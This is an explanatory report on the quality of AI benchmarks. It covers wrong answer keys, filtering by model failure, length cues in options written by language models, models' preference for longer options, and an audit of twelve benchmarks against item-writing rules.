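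The first scores were low partly because the organisers had removed the questions that models could answer. They warn that small changes near zero are not a strong sign of progress. Wrong answers in the key matter more now that scores are high. If 15.4% of the keyed answers were wrong and models never gave those answers, a perfect test-taker would score about 85%, and a model that scored 74.2% would have got 88% of the correctly keyed questions right.

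The real limit on scores is uncertain, because some disputed answer keys are correct and models can match some of the wrong ones. FutureHouse noticed that AI research tools often gave HLE's answer to the ampule question, apparently because a set of pharmacy slides on the web is easy to misread. A model that searches the web can therefore earn a point by repeating the contributor's probable mistake.

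### Leipzig: some models may succeed

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) used a less strict entry rule. It presents 100 questions in research-level mathematics from 49 mathematicians, most of them written during a three-day workshop. Five models attempted each question once, and the submission system accepted the question only if at most three of them answered correctly.

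This rule lets through more of the sound questions, so a smaller share of the keys is wrong, as in the upper rows of the table above. It also produces evidence about the keys, because contributors had to choose answers that nobody could realistically guess, such as a particular polynomial. When a model arrives at the same answer as the contributor, both are probably right. For 59 of the final 100 questions, at least one of the five models gave the correct answer on entry. HLE's filter discarded exact-answer questions that had this kind of confirmation.

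Contributors also had to avoid questions that models fail for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. For example, a model might fail a question that uses π as a variable name because it takes π for the number. Solutions could not depend on unpublished results, although HLE allowed this. Many contributors found this restriction frustrating because they wanted to ask about their current research.

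The limit of three correct answers was a hard rule for everyone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each question against the guidelines before the five models tried it, so the rule on misreadings was hard at most for problems that these two models could foresee. A misreading may only become apparent once a model has answered, and following the rule then depended on contributors, who could read the models' replies and often revised their questions afterwards.

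After the models attempted a question, its contributor had to write out a full solution, and several contributors found a mistake in their own answer while doing so. All contributors could then inspect one another's questions, and a language model reviewed every submission. This review flagged 16 possible problems and led to 12 mostly minor revisions, and the organisers removed three questions. During later test runs, authors corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

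When a model disagreed with the answer key, the Leipzig team treated this as a sign of difficulty and a reason to recheck the key. They also asked the people who wrote the questions that no model had solved to review them again. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, since wrong keys are most likely among the questions that every model fails.

### One failed attempt is weak evidence

The Leipzig questions also show how much the result of a single attempt depends on luck. Stump and colleagues had three of the models try every question 20 times. GPT-5.5 solved 27 questions every time, 25 never, and the other 48 in only some runs. A model that solves a question half the time will fail a one-attempt entry test on it half the time, so a contributor who keeps resubmitting small variations will soon find one that the model fails.

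| Date (2026) | Models or configurations | Attempts per question | Solved by the best one | Never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The rows are not comparable, because the later tests used newer models and allowed web search and code. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code and work at maximum effort. Later scores may also be higher because the questions have been public since June, without their answers, and some of the papers behind them have come out.

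A rule that defines difficulty by what models can't do goes out of date as models improve. In four months, the best result from a single attempt rose from 44 to 91. For 99 of the 100 questions, at least one model has now produced the official answer, so there is much less reason to suspect that those answers are wrong. This confirmation isn't fully independent for the three answers that the authors changed to match GPT-5.5 Pro.

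### Humanity's First Exam: easy for people

Test writers can also select questions that models fail but that require no specialist knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming.

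The researchers, who work at Google, started with social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 questions, using public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams as well, and sorted the skills involved into 23 categories. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, so that models could not have seen them before. Each seed had to meet these conditions:

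- It tests a single skill, so that a wrong answer shows what the model can't do.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four tries.
- Reviewers agree that the task and the failure are easy to explain, that people can solve it "without domain expertise", and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

The reviewers answered yes or no on each part of the last condition, and a seed needed a yes on every part. That made the ban on specialist knowledge a hard rule, although it still relied on the reviewers' idea of what ordinary people know. PIQA's makers instead removed items on which workers disagreed, which caught specialist terms only when workers guessed differently. Asking directly whether a question requires expertise is more likely to catch one that a few knowledgeable checkers happen to get right.

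The failure condition is far looser than HLE's. Five models get four tries each, and a question qualifies if any of the 20 attempts fails. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of failing, a question would qualify 64% of the time, so most sound questions with a small weakness would get in. Questions with wrong answer keys would get in too, but those errors are much easier to spot because a reviewer can count the mugs in a few seconds.

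The conditions were met by 321 seeds. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the final benchmark has 136 groups of four questions, each made up of a seed and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout. So fewer than half of the seeds were used in the final test.

The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so very few of the answer keys can be wrong unless the models share the question writers' mistakes. When a model has to be right across repeated tries and variations, the average for those five falls to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A seed was included only if at least one model got it wrong, so these results don't measure how often models fail on easy questions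 in general.

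## Items written by language models: length rules inside the prompt

People wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, but in many newer benchmarks a language model writes the items, and its prompt replaces the annotation guidelines. The published prompts for two benchmarks from November 2026 each include a rule on the length of the answer options. If the model fully followed one of these rules, it would remove the usual length cue but create a new one.

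In 2024, Roemmele and Gordon had language models write items in the style of COPA, a cause-and-effect test from 2011. Models that answered the original items well were also better at writing new ones.

### Fifteen characters apart, and never the longest

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the facts about a language that primary teachers need to teach reading. It has 135 items on Kiswahili and 137 on English. A language model lists the facts in curriculum documents, teacher guides and pupils' books, then writes questions about those facts in English. Some questions need a short written answer and others have four options. One multiple-choice question asks how many consonant sounds the letters "d" and "h" together stand for in the Kiswahili word "fedha". The options are "one single sound" (the correct answer), "three separate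 sounds", "two separate sounds" and "no sound at all".

The prompt's length rule, labeled a "hard constraint", requires all four options to be within about 15 characters of one another and forbids the right one from being the longest or the most complete. The "fedha" item complies, with options of 15 to 21 characters and a right answer that is the second shortest. But 15 characters is a generous allowance for options this short, since it would permit a 5-character option alongside one of 20. When the options are single words, almost the only effective limit on length is that the right answer can't be the longest.

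Going by the published account, the "hard constraint" on length is a soft rule that a second model reviews. This model compares every candidate item with 15 quality rules, including the one on length, and records which ones the item breaks, but its prompt forbids it to change or delete anything. Lelièvre and colleagues don't report whether a failed candidate could still go forward or how many failed on length. They also don't describe a script that counts characters, although a few lines of code would do it.

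Later steps may have removed some length cues by accident. Ten models answered the candidate items, and the team dropped every item that all ten got right, which was 85 of 307 in Kiswahili and 217 of 377 in English. An item with an obvious cue to the answer is likely to be among these. But the team also favoured items that separate strong models from weak ones, and a cue that only the strong models notice separates them very well.

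Experts then reviewed the remaining 150 Kiswahili items, rejecting 15, and the remaining 140 English items, rejecting 3. They objected to duplicates, answers visible in the stem, questions with several defensible answers, and questions that tested the wrong thing, such as expertise in linguistics. The reported reasons do not include length, perhaps because the model followed the length rule or because the experts did not compare lengths.

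### What a guesser gains from the rule

If the right option is never the longest of four, a guesser who knows this can cross out the longest and choose among the other three, which raises the expected score from 25% to 33%. With fewer options, the same rule would raise the score more.

| Options per item | Random guessing | Guessing after crossing out the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
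| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

Anyone can read the rule in the published prompt. A model could also learn it from enough solved items, but the team has released only 20 per language and holds back the rest.

A model that hasn't learned that the longest option is never correct might do worse than chance on the items it can't answer. Suppose it knows the answer to 40% of the four-option items. If it picks at random on the rest, it scores 55%, and if it avoids the longest option, it scores 60%. But if it always picks the longest option, because long answers are often right elsewhere, it gets all the remaining items wrong and scores 40%. Compared with random guessing, the rule can therefore lower the score of a model that doesn't know it by up to 15 points, but raises the score of one that does by only 5.

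This matters most for weak models, which guess most often, and the benchmark's main finding is about them. The best models score above 90% in both languages. The best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scores 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili. Even if all the items had four options and this model picked the longest whenever it guessed, guessing at random instead would have added only about 12 points to its Kiswahili score. So most of the 40-point gap must have another cause.

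A better rule is to balance the right option's position in the length order across the whole set of items. In a four-option test, the right answer should be the longest in a quarter of the items, the second longest in another quarter, and so on. If p₁ is the share of items in which the right option is the longest, p₂ the share in which it is the second longest, and so on, then someone who looks only at this order can score at most

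max(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

If the right option in four-option items is equally likely to have each length rank, from shortest to longest, a guesser who looks only at length can expect to score 25%. If the right option is never the longest, the best length-based strategy scores at least 33%, and sometimes much more. For example, a writer who overcorrects by making the right option the shortest in half the items still follows the rule, but a guesser who always picks the shortest option scores 50%.

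A limit on the spread of lengths is still useful alongside the balance. Suppose that right answers are ten characters longer than the next option when they are the longest, while distractors are only two characters longer. The size of the gap would give away some answers even if the positions were perfectly balanced.

Lelièvre and colleagues checked that the right answers are spread evenly over the letters A to D. Shuffling the options easily fixes an uneven spread, but it doesn't change which option is the longest. To balance lengths, a team can tell the model, before it writes each item, where the right option should rank by length, or choose a balanced set from a larger pool. Lelièvre and colleagues' pipeline already generates about twice as many items as it needs and balances the selection by topic and school grade. It could also balance by length if the prompt allowed the right option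 to be the longest in some items.

### KLEAR: a model and human reviewers behind the rule

A model can fail an exam question because it lacks the knowledge or because it can't apply it. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had GPT-5.5 turn questions from three Korean benchmarks into new ones that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. One original question describes how investigators hang charcoal above fire debris to collect traces of the substance that fed the fire, and asks for the name of the method. A harder version adds a hot water bath and a little solvent, which hint at other methods, so the test-taker has to work out which method the case describes.

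The prompt requires options to match in length, grammatical structure and level of detail. It sets no character limit, but includes a warning that a correct option longer or more specific than the others is itself a cue.

The prompt also describes a pilot in which several supposedly hard questions turned out to be easy. This is attributed mainly to test-takers being able to find the right answer without making the judgement the question was about, not to the rule on matching lengths. Length can let test-takers skip that judgement, but so can grammar, detail, or distractors that are easy to rule out on other grounds. Some pilot questions had also changed from asking, for example, who was liable to asking which rule to consult, which made them markedly easier. An attempt to fix a different problem left other questions that anyone could answer by matching an option to a stated fact, and accuracy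 rose to about 90%.

The later prompt bans all of these. It also has the model explain, for each distractor, which mistake leads to it and why nobody can eliminate it without making the central judgement. The recorded lessons are therefore mostly about the logic of the options. Kim and colleagues do not report how many pilot items failed on length.

The finished prompt warned against shortcuts but didn't prevent them by itself. GPT-5.5, now acting as auditor, judged 1,964 candidates against eleven criteria. One criterion was that no shortcut, including the form of the options, should be enough to identify the right answer. A third of the candidates (33.5%) failed this criterion, more than failed any other.

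Each failed candidate was revised once. Revision fixed 64% of the shortcut failures but introduced 209 new ones, so by a rough count more than a quarter of the revised candidates still had a shortcut. To go forward, a candidate had to pass all eleven criteria, and GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, had to answer it incorrectly. Only 623 candidates met both conditions. Requiring candidates to pass every criterion made the ban on shortcuts a hard rule, though its strictness depended on the auditor's judgement.

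Professional annotators then reviewed 301 of the remaining items. They judged, among other things, whether length, grammar or format alone gave clues to the answer, and found such clues in 5.0% of the items that GPT-5.5 had approved. That figure includes clues unrelated to length, as in the paper's example, where the stem described a place name as outdated and so ruled out the two options that used it. After a last round of repairs, 287 questions remained.

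The annotators had a stricter standard than the auditor, who passed an item if shortcuts left at least two possible answers. The annotators were supposed to fail an item if they could rule out even some of the options. If the right answer were never the longest, the auditor would still pass the items, because ruling out the longest option leaves three. The annotators would be unlikely to notice the pattern either, because it appears only across items, and both they and the auditor judged one item at a time.

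### A repaired item that still has a cue

One repair shows how hard it is to make options equal in length by instruction. The question asks which of four underground facilities justifies the largest value of a number that engineers use to decide how much support a tunnel needs. The right answer is a mine-side cavern that workers will fill in after use, because a temporary space needs less support. The auditor rejected the first version because the right option had 57 Korean characters, counting spaces, while the others had 10 or 11.

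In the revised version, which Kim and colleagues present as an example of a successful repair, all four options describe how the facility will be used. Their lengths now range from 33 to 49 characters, a large improvement, but the right option is still the longest. The item would fail the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark's rule on both counts. The other three options all describe facilities that will "keep" housing or carrying something, so the cavern stands out even to someone who hasn't read the question.

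The weak model that screened the candidates may have introduced a bias in the other direction. If GPT-5-nano tends to pick long options when it guesses, it will get more items right when the right option is long, and the filter will remove those items. Among the remaining items, the right option will be the longest less often than chance. Nobody has reported GPT-5-nano's length preference or how KLEAR's right answers rank by length. The team did rearrange the options of 192 questions to balance how often each letter was the right answer.

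Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that giving the model explicit material to work from is more effective than an instruction alone. The new questions must not require any knowledge beyond that of the original. In the main procedure, GPT-5.5 first lists all the permitted knowledge and then writes the question from that list. Kim and colleagues also generated 108 questions with the same instruction but no list. Of these, 20.4% needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% of 108 questions written with the list. The list made the rule much easier to follow, much as a sentence to edit had helped human writers avoid giveaways, but it made no clear difference to the number of shortcuts.

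### Do models prefer longer options?

A length cue affects scores only if models respond to length. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, an October 2026 study of models that answer questions about pictures. Researchers built 5,976 four-option items about birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. Each item shows a photo and asks which description fits it. GPT-4o rewrote the options of each base question in four ways: all long, all about half as long, only the right one short, and only the right one long. In one set of items, the options name the species or model. In the other, they only describe its appearance.

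The table gives the accuracy of three commercial models on the bird photos.

| Model | Names in the options | All long | All short | Only the right one short | Only the right one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| o4-mini | No | 71.7% | 66.0% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 89.5% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 95.8% |
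| o4-mini | Yes | 81.7% | 81.3% | 73.3% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 72.2% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 85.2% |

The large gap between the last two columns exaggerates the effect of length, because a longer description also contains more details to compare with the photo. Comparing "all short" with "only the right one short" is fairer, because the right option is short in both and only the distractors get longer. Without names, GPT-4o scored 18 points lower with the longer distractors, and o4-mini scored 22 points lower. The added details should have made the distractors easier to reject, so a preference for longer text is a plausible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost no points on the birds but lost 12 on the dogs.

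Names in the options reduced the effect, as expected if models rely on length mainly when they are unsure. The results with blurred photos also suggest this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 11.7% on blurred birds when only the right option was short, less than half the score expected from random guessing. When only the right option was long, it scored 83.7%. It behaved much like the naive guesser who picks the longest option, whom a "never the longest" rule would penalise. However, the length differences here were much larger than 15 characters, so the penalty in a benchmark with that limit is probably smaller.

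The researchers also tried to correct for the preference when the model answers. One method divides each option's log-probability by its length, as Global PIQA does for base models. On clear bird photos without names, this raised Qwen's score from 26.6% to 41.9% when the right option was short, but lowered it from 93.4% to 85.8% when the right option was long. The best-performing method requires knowing in advance whether the right option is the short or the long one, which a real test-taker wouldn't know.

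All three commercial models in the table predate 2026, and nobody has shown whether the newest ones behave the same way. There is less evidence on text-only questions. According to *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that language models are biased towards wordy options in these questions too, and that further training didn't remove the bias.

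### Changing the format

Test makers can sometimes change the format so that a cue no longer helps, instead of asking writers to avoid it. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) did this for cues in the letters and order of the options. To measure such cues, they created NonsenseQA, which has 1,000 questions with four options each. The questions and options are made of random words, and the "right" answers are chosen at random. Nobody can know the answers, so an unbiased test-taker should score about 25%.

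The researchers tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and put five solved examples in the prompt. In most runs, they moved the right answer to the same position in the examples and the test questions. A model could therefore score highly by picking that position, without understanding anything. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the examples' answers.

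Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters A to D with four identical dashes and asked models to write out the full text of their answer. A small language model matched each reply to the most similar option. Median scores on NonsenseQA fell by 12.5 to 52 points, and several models came close to 25%, although some stayed around 50%.

On five real benchmarks, the new format hardly lowered average accuracy. It also made scores depend less on the order of the options. Across all models and benchmarks, the variance between orderings fell to about a third on average, but on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the variance hardly changed.

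Dashes don't change which option is longest. But NonsenseQA would be a good way to measure a preference for long options in text. Its options are one to six random words with no useful information, so the longer ones don't add the kind of detail that complicates the photo study. It would be enough to count how often each model picks the longest option, which Nowak and colleagues don't report.

Only a format without options removes the length cue entirely. The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark uses this format for its short-answer items, such as one that asks for the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb ("ukanusho"). These items are exempt from the length rule because they have no options to compare, but they are harder to mark. Three language models judge each reply against a list of accepted answers, and all three agreed on 97.0% of the Kiswahili replies and 92.1% of the English ones.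 The judges are not allowed to accept a synonym that isn't on the list, so a correct answer missing from the list is marked wrong. When a native speaker reviewed the Kiswahili items, most of the edits added valid answers that the model had left out.

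## An audit of twelve benchmarks against 19 item-writing rules

Exam writers had rules about option length long before anyone put such a rule in a prompt for a language model. Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing published one of the most cited collections of item-writing rules in 1989. In July 2026, Balepur and colleagues presented an audit of twelve language model benchmarks against 19 such rules. In seven of the benchmarks, about 90% or more of the items broke at least two rules. Models scored lower on these items, though it is less clear how much of the difference the flaws caused.

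### Where the 19 rules come from

The list comes from a study of nursing exams. Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006), in *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*, gathered 32 common guidelines from the literature, including Haladyna and Downing's work. They checked 250 questions from one nursing department against these guidelines and found breaches of 19. They then used those 19 to assess all 2,770 questions the department had set from 2001 to 2005. So the list records the mistakes nursing teachers made, and crowdworkers or language models may make others.

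Of the 2,770 questions, 46% had at least one flaw and 12% had two or more. The table shows some of the rules, with examples that Balepur and colleagues found in language model benchmarks. The last column lists effects one would expect from reading the item, not measured ones.

| Rule | Item that breaks it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The stem asks one clear question | "What are social?" | Harder |
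| Only one option is best | Asks where to get something woollen that can't be worn, and offers both a fabric store and a clothing factory | Harder |
| Every distractor is plausible | Asks for a probability and offers 1.5 | Easier |
| The right option doesn't repeat words from the stem | Mentions returning to work, and the answer is "leave work" | Easier |
| Options are similar in length and detail | Offers "a large jet engine" beside a nine-word definition of a storm | Depends on which is right |
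| Numbers are in ascending order | Lists 18, 22, 20, 30 and 28 cm | Little or none |

The length rule has changed slightly. Tarrant and colleagues counted questions in which the longest option was correct (4.8%), whereas Balepur and colleagues also count items with an unusually long distractor. The newer version works better for judging one item at a time. By chance alone, the correct answer should be the longest in 25% of four-option questions and 20% of five-option questions. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, a study of 46 university exams, reports this "flaw" in 20.6% of the multiple-choice questions. The reviewers may have counted only options that were noticeably longer, but rewriting every such question would create the same cue as a prompt that forbids the correct answer from being the longest.

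### What the flaws did to students

Measuring the effect of a flaw requires two versions of the same question, one with the flaw and one without. Pham, Besanko and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, ten for each of ten flaws, and gave 263 medical students a mock exam with one version of each question (*Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, 2018). Five of the flaws made a statistically significant difference to student performance.

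| Flaw | Score with the flaw | Score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main idea is in the options, not the stem | 50.8% | 64.0% | −13.1 points |
| Negatively phrased stem | 60.7% | 50.3% | +10.4 points |
| A term named after a person hints at the answer | 71.3% | 63.0% | +8.3 points |
| Implausible distractors | 51.5% | 47.0% | +4.5 points |
| The longest option is correct | 66.2% | 61.9% | +4.4 points |

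Pham and colleagues had expected negative phrasing to make questions harder. They suggest that writers of such questions often make the odd one out too obvious. The result for length is the least secure of the five (p = 0.047), because testing ten flaws can easily produce one such result by chance. The students also chose their group by surname, so assignment was not quite random.

The effects of the flaws almost cancelled out. Scores on flawed questions were about two points higher than on their clean versions in one half of the exam and about one point lower in the other. Small average effects can still matter near a pass mark. According to Tarrant and colleagues, Downing's *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005) classified 46% of the questions in four medical school exams as flawed. Without those questions, 10% to 15% of the students who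 failed would have passed.

Moore argues in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (2026) that simply counting flaws hides their effects, because some give the answer away while others confuse the reader. Moore, who also worked on the benchmark audit, sorted the 19 flaws by their expected effect and applied the scheme to 1,230 questions in medicine, mathematics and computer science. As expected, confusing flaws were associated with response times 14% to 29% longer, and longer times were associated with harder questions. Flaws that give the answer away had no significant effect on response time, although they should have shortened it.

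### How BenchMarker judges an item

Balepur and colleagues' toolkit, BenchMarker, uses language models as judges. It sends each item to a judge 19 times, once per rule. The prompt gives the rule, guidelines for applying it, three items that break it and three that follow it. The judge returns "pass" or "fail" with a short explanation, and borderline items pass. Checking one item costs 10 to 15 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge.

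To test the judges, a graduate researcher labelled 3,419 combinations of an item and a rule. A second researcher labelled 50 for each rule and agreed with the first at least 85% of the time on every rule. The main measure of agreement between judge and human is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is more informative than plain agreement when flaws are rare. On benchmark items, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label 82% of the time, but a judge that always answered "pass" would have agreed 74% of the time. Its kappa was 0.53.

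Gemini's kappa was only 0.33 on 4,123 existing labels for students' exam questions. Flaws were so rare in these questions that always answering "pass" would have matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemini. The published figures imply that about seven in ten of Gemini's "fail" verdicts contradicted the human label.

False alarms add up over 19 rules. If the judges wrongly failed a perfect item 5% of the time on each rule, independently, they would mark about a quarter of perfect items as having two or more flaws. Balepur and colleagues reduced the errors by using the judge that tested best on each rule, five models in all. Agreement also varies a lot between rules. For Command R, an open model they recommend to researchers without access to commercial ones, kappa was 0.94 for spotting "none of the above" but 0.34 for unequal lengths. A script that counts characters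 would be cheaper and more consistent for the length rule.

### Shortcuts and reconstructed questions

A separate check is for items that models solve from the options alone but whose questions they fail to reconstruct. It uses a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge accepts a reconstruction if someone who could answer the reconstructed question could probably answer the real one.

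The answer options for one item are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options and picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but one that infers that the question is about recycling has not. Models solved 84% of the sampled items in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, from the options alone, but under this definition only 14% counted as having shortcuts.

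GPT-5 agreed with people fairly well on whether two questions matched (κ = 0.61). But a failed match doesn't prove that the options contain a cue, because a model can also guess correctly. In AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, models solved 22% of the items without the question, about the rate expected from random guessing. Five numbers aren't enough to reconstruct an algebra problem, so nearly all of these correct answers counted as shortcuts. The audit therefore lists shortcuts in 20% of AQuA's items, though most of them may be lucky guesses.

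### Exam questions broke fewer rules

The audit covers up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. Ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere then answered the items, and the accuracy figures are averages over those models.

| Benchmark | Source of the items | Items with two or more flaws | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (maths) | Exams | 25% | 74% | 79% |
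| ARC | Exams | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| AQuA | Exams | 44% | 68% | 81% |
| MMLU | Exams | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and models | 77% | 45% | 57% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Social IQa | Crowdworkers | 95% | 79% | 97% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 96% | 77% | 89% |
| QASC | Crowdworkers | 97% | 60% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's authors | 97% | 77% | 93% |
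| HellaSwag | Mostly a language model | 100% | 78% | no such items |

The four exam-based benchmarks had the fewest flawed items. The judges' many false alarms on exam questions can't explain this, since they would raise the exams' counts. But some of the rules suit exams better than other formats. One forbids stems that end mid-sentence, and every HellaSwag item asks for the continuation of a text, so a high count for HellaSwag partly reflects its task.

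A drawback of exam questions is that many are already online. BenchMarker found 45% of MMLU's items and 38% of ARC's almost word for word on the web, often on flashcard and tutoring sites, compared with 4% of OpenBookQA's. Models scored 85% on the MMLU items that were online and 75% on the others. Memorisation could explain the gap, but popular study questions may also be easier.

### The gap in accuracy is not the cost of the flaws

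Across all the benchmarks, models averaged 75% on items with two or more flaws and 83% on the rest. The paper's table lists the difference as 9.83, but this is a percentage of the lower score, and the gap is between seven and eight percentage points. Models scored lower on items with two or more flaws in all eleven benchmarks that allow a comparison, but some of the largest gaps are based on few items. TruthfulQA has only about a dozen items with fewer than two flaws.

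These are different items, whereas the medical students' exam used two versions of the same item. A question on a difficult topic may need a longer stem and more qualifications, which may lead the judges to rate it as unclear, but the question would still be hard if an editor rewrote it perfectly. The judges were also among the models taking the test. If Gemini misunderstands a question, it may both rate the wording as unclear and answer wrongly. That would produce a gap even if human readers found the question clear.

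Flaws could still plausibly lower scores overall, because four of the five most common ones make the question harder to understand: unfocused stems, stems that don't state the problem, unclear wording, and options that don't fit the stem grammatically. The fifth, implausible distractors, should make items easier.

Models averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without, although shortcuts should also raise scores by offering a second route to the right answer. This may be partly because the check excludes items whose question the models can guess, which are probably easier and more familiar. If the check counts every item that models solve from the options alone, the expected gap appears, with averages of 85% on those items and 69% on the others. But that comparison is just as hard to interpret, because models will naturally do well on items they can solve without seeing the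 question.

### Small changes in the ranking

Balepur and colleagues also ranked the ten models on the items with fewer than two flaws. For comparison, they drew 100 random sets of the same size. The table shows the top four models.

| Model | All items | Random sets | Fewer than two flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 91.6% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.4% (2nd) | 90.8% (3rd) | 93.7% (4th) |
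| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 90.9% (2nd) | 96.1% (1st) |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.8% (4th) | 89.9% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) |

Gemini and Claude each moved two places between the first column and the last. Balepur and colleagues report that the change was larger than random sampling would produce. A random sample of all the items should give about the same scores as the full set, but GPT-5 scored almost four points higher on the random sets. So the random sets probably had the same mix of benchmarks as the cleaner items, with more questions from ARC and fewer from CommonsenseQA than the full set. That makes them the fairer baseline, and compared with them, no model moved more than one place.

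Gemini 2.5 Pro judged seven of the 19 rules, more than any other model, and it came first on the items that passed. This may be a coincidence, since its lead over GPT-5 is only 0.3 points, or the audit could have partly selected questions that Gemini can interpret easily. Repeating the ranking with judges from a company whose models aren't in the comparison would help distinguish these explanations.

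### Repairs that traded one fault for another

Balepur and colleagues also ran the toolkit on corrected versions of two benchmarks. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options instead of four.

| Flaw | Original | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| **HellaSwag to GoldenSwag** | | |
| More than one right answer | 18% | 4% |
| Unequal option lengths | 52% | 43% |
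| Grammatical inconsistency | 68% | 79% |
| **MMLU to MMLU-Pro** | | |
| More than one right answer | 10% | 22% |
| Implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |

HellaSwag's makers took short texts from video captions and how-to articles and had OpenAI's first GPT model write the wrong endings. They kept the endings that models found hardest to reject, and human reviewers checked the result. For *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov, Nee and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine all 10,042 public items. It judged 40% of the opening texts ungrammatical and found another ending as good as the one marked correct in 21% of the items. When the researchers removed the opening text, on average 68% of a model's predictions stayed the same.

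Length also affected scores. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't. Chizhov and colleagues recommend that the right answer be equally likely to have any rank by length, but their own filter doesn't enforce this. It removed every item in which the longest and shortest endings differed by more than 30%. Among items with a difference of 15% to 30%, it removed only those in which the longest ending was right. The right ending is now never the longest in that group, which is a new length cue.

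The filter also removed items with grammatical or logical faults and items that at least seven of ten models answered correctly without the opening text. That left 1,525 items, 15% of the original. The smaller models then scored below chance without the opening text, as expected, because the filter had removed items they answered correctly.

Because GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, the filter can't have made any item less grammatical. The share of inconsistent items rose because the filter removed a larger share of the consistent ones. The two teams also seem to mean different things by grammar. Chizhov and colleagues looked for incorrect sentences, while the exam rule requires all options to have the same structure, and four endings can be correct sentences without sharing a structure. The results for length are similarly mismatched. Every GoldenSwag item meets the 30% limit, which was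 a hard rule, yet BenchMarker's judge flags 43% of them for length.

In MMLU-Pro, language models wrote the extra distractors. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the right answer is "zero". A model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, or from about 72% to 59% after correcting for lucky guesses, since MMLU questions have four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. Some of that fall must come from models being marked wrong for choosing a second right answer.

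However, the new distractors may not be worse individually. If 10% of four-option items have a second right answer among their three distractors, then about 27% of ten-option items would have one among nine distractors of the same quality. MMLU-Pro's rate is slightly lower, at 22%. For implausible distractors, the same calculation predicts 20%, and the audit found 17%. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks don't contain exactly the same questions, but it suggests that the added flaws came more from the number of distractors than from the model's writing.

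### Asking models to rewrite flawed items

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Balepur and colleagues gave three models items from this benchmark, listed the flaws BenchMarker had found in each item, and asked for corrected versions.

| Rewriting model | Two or more flaws, before | After | No flaws after | At least one new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
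| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

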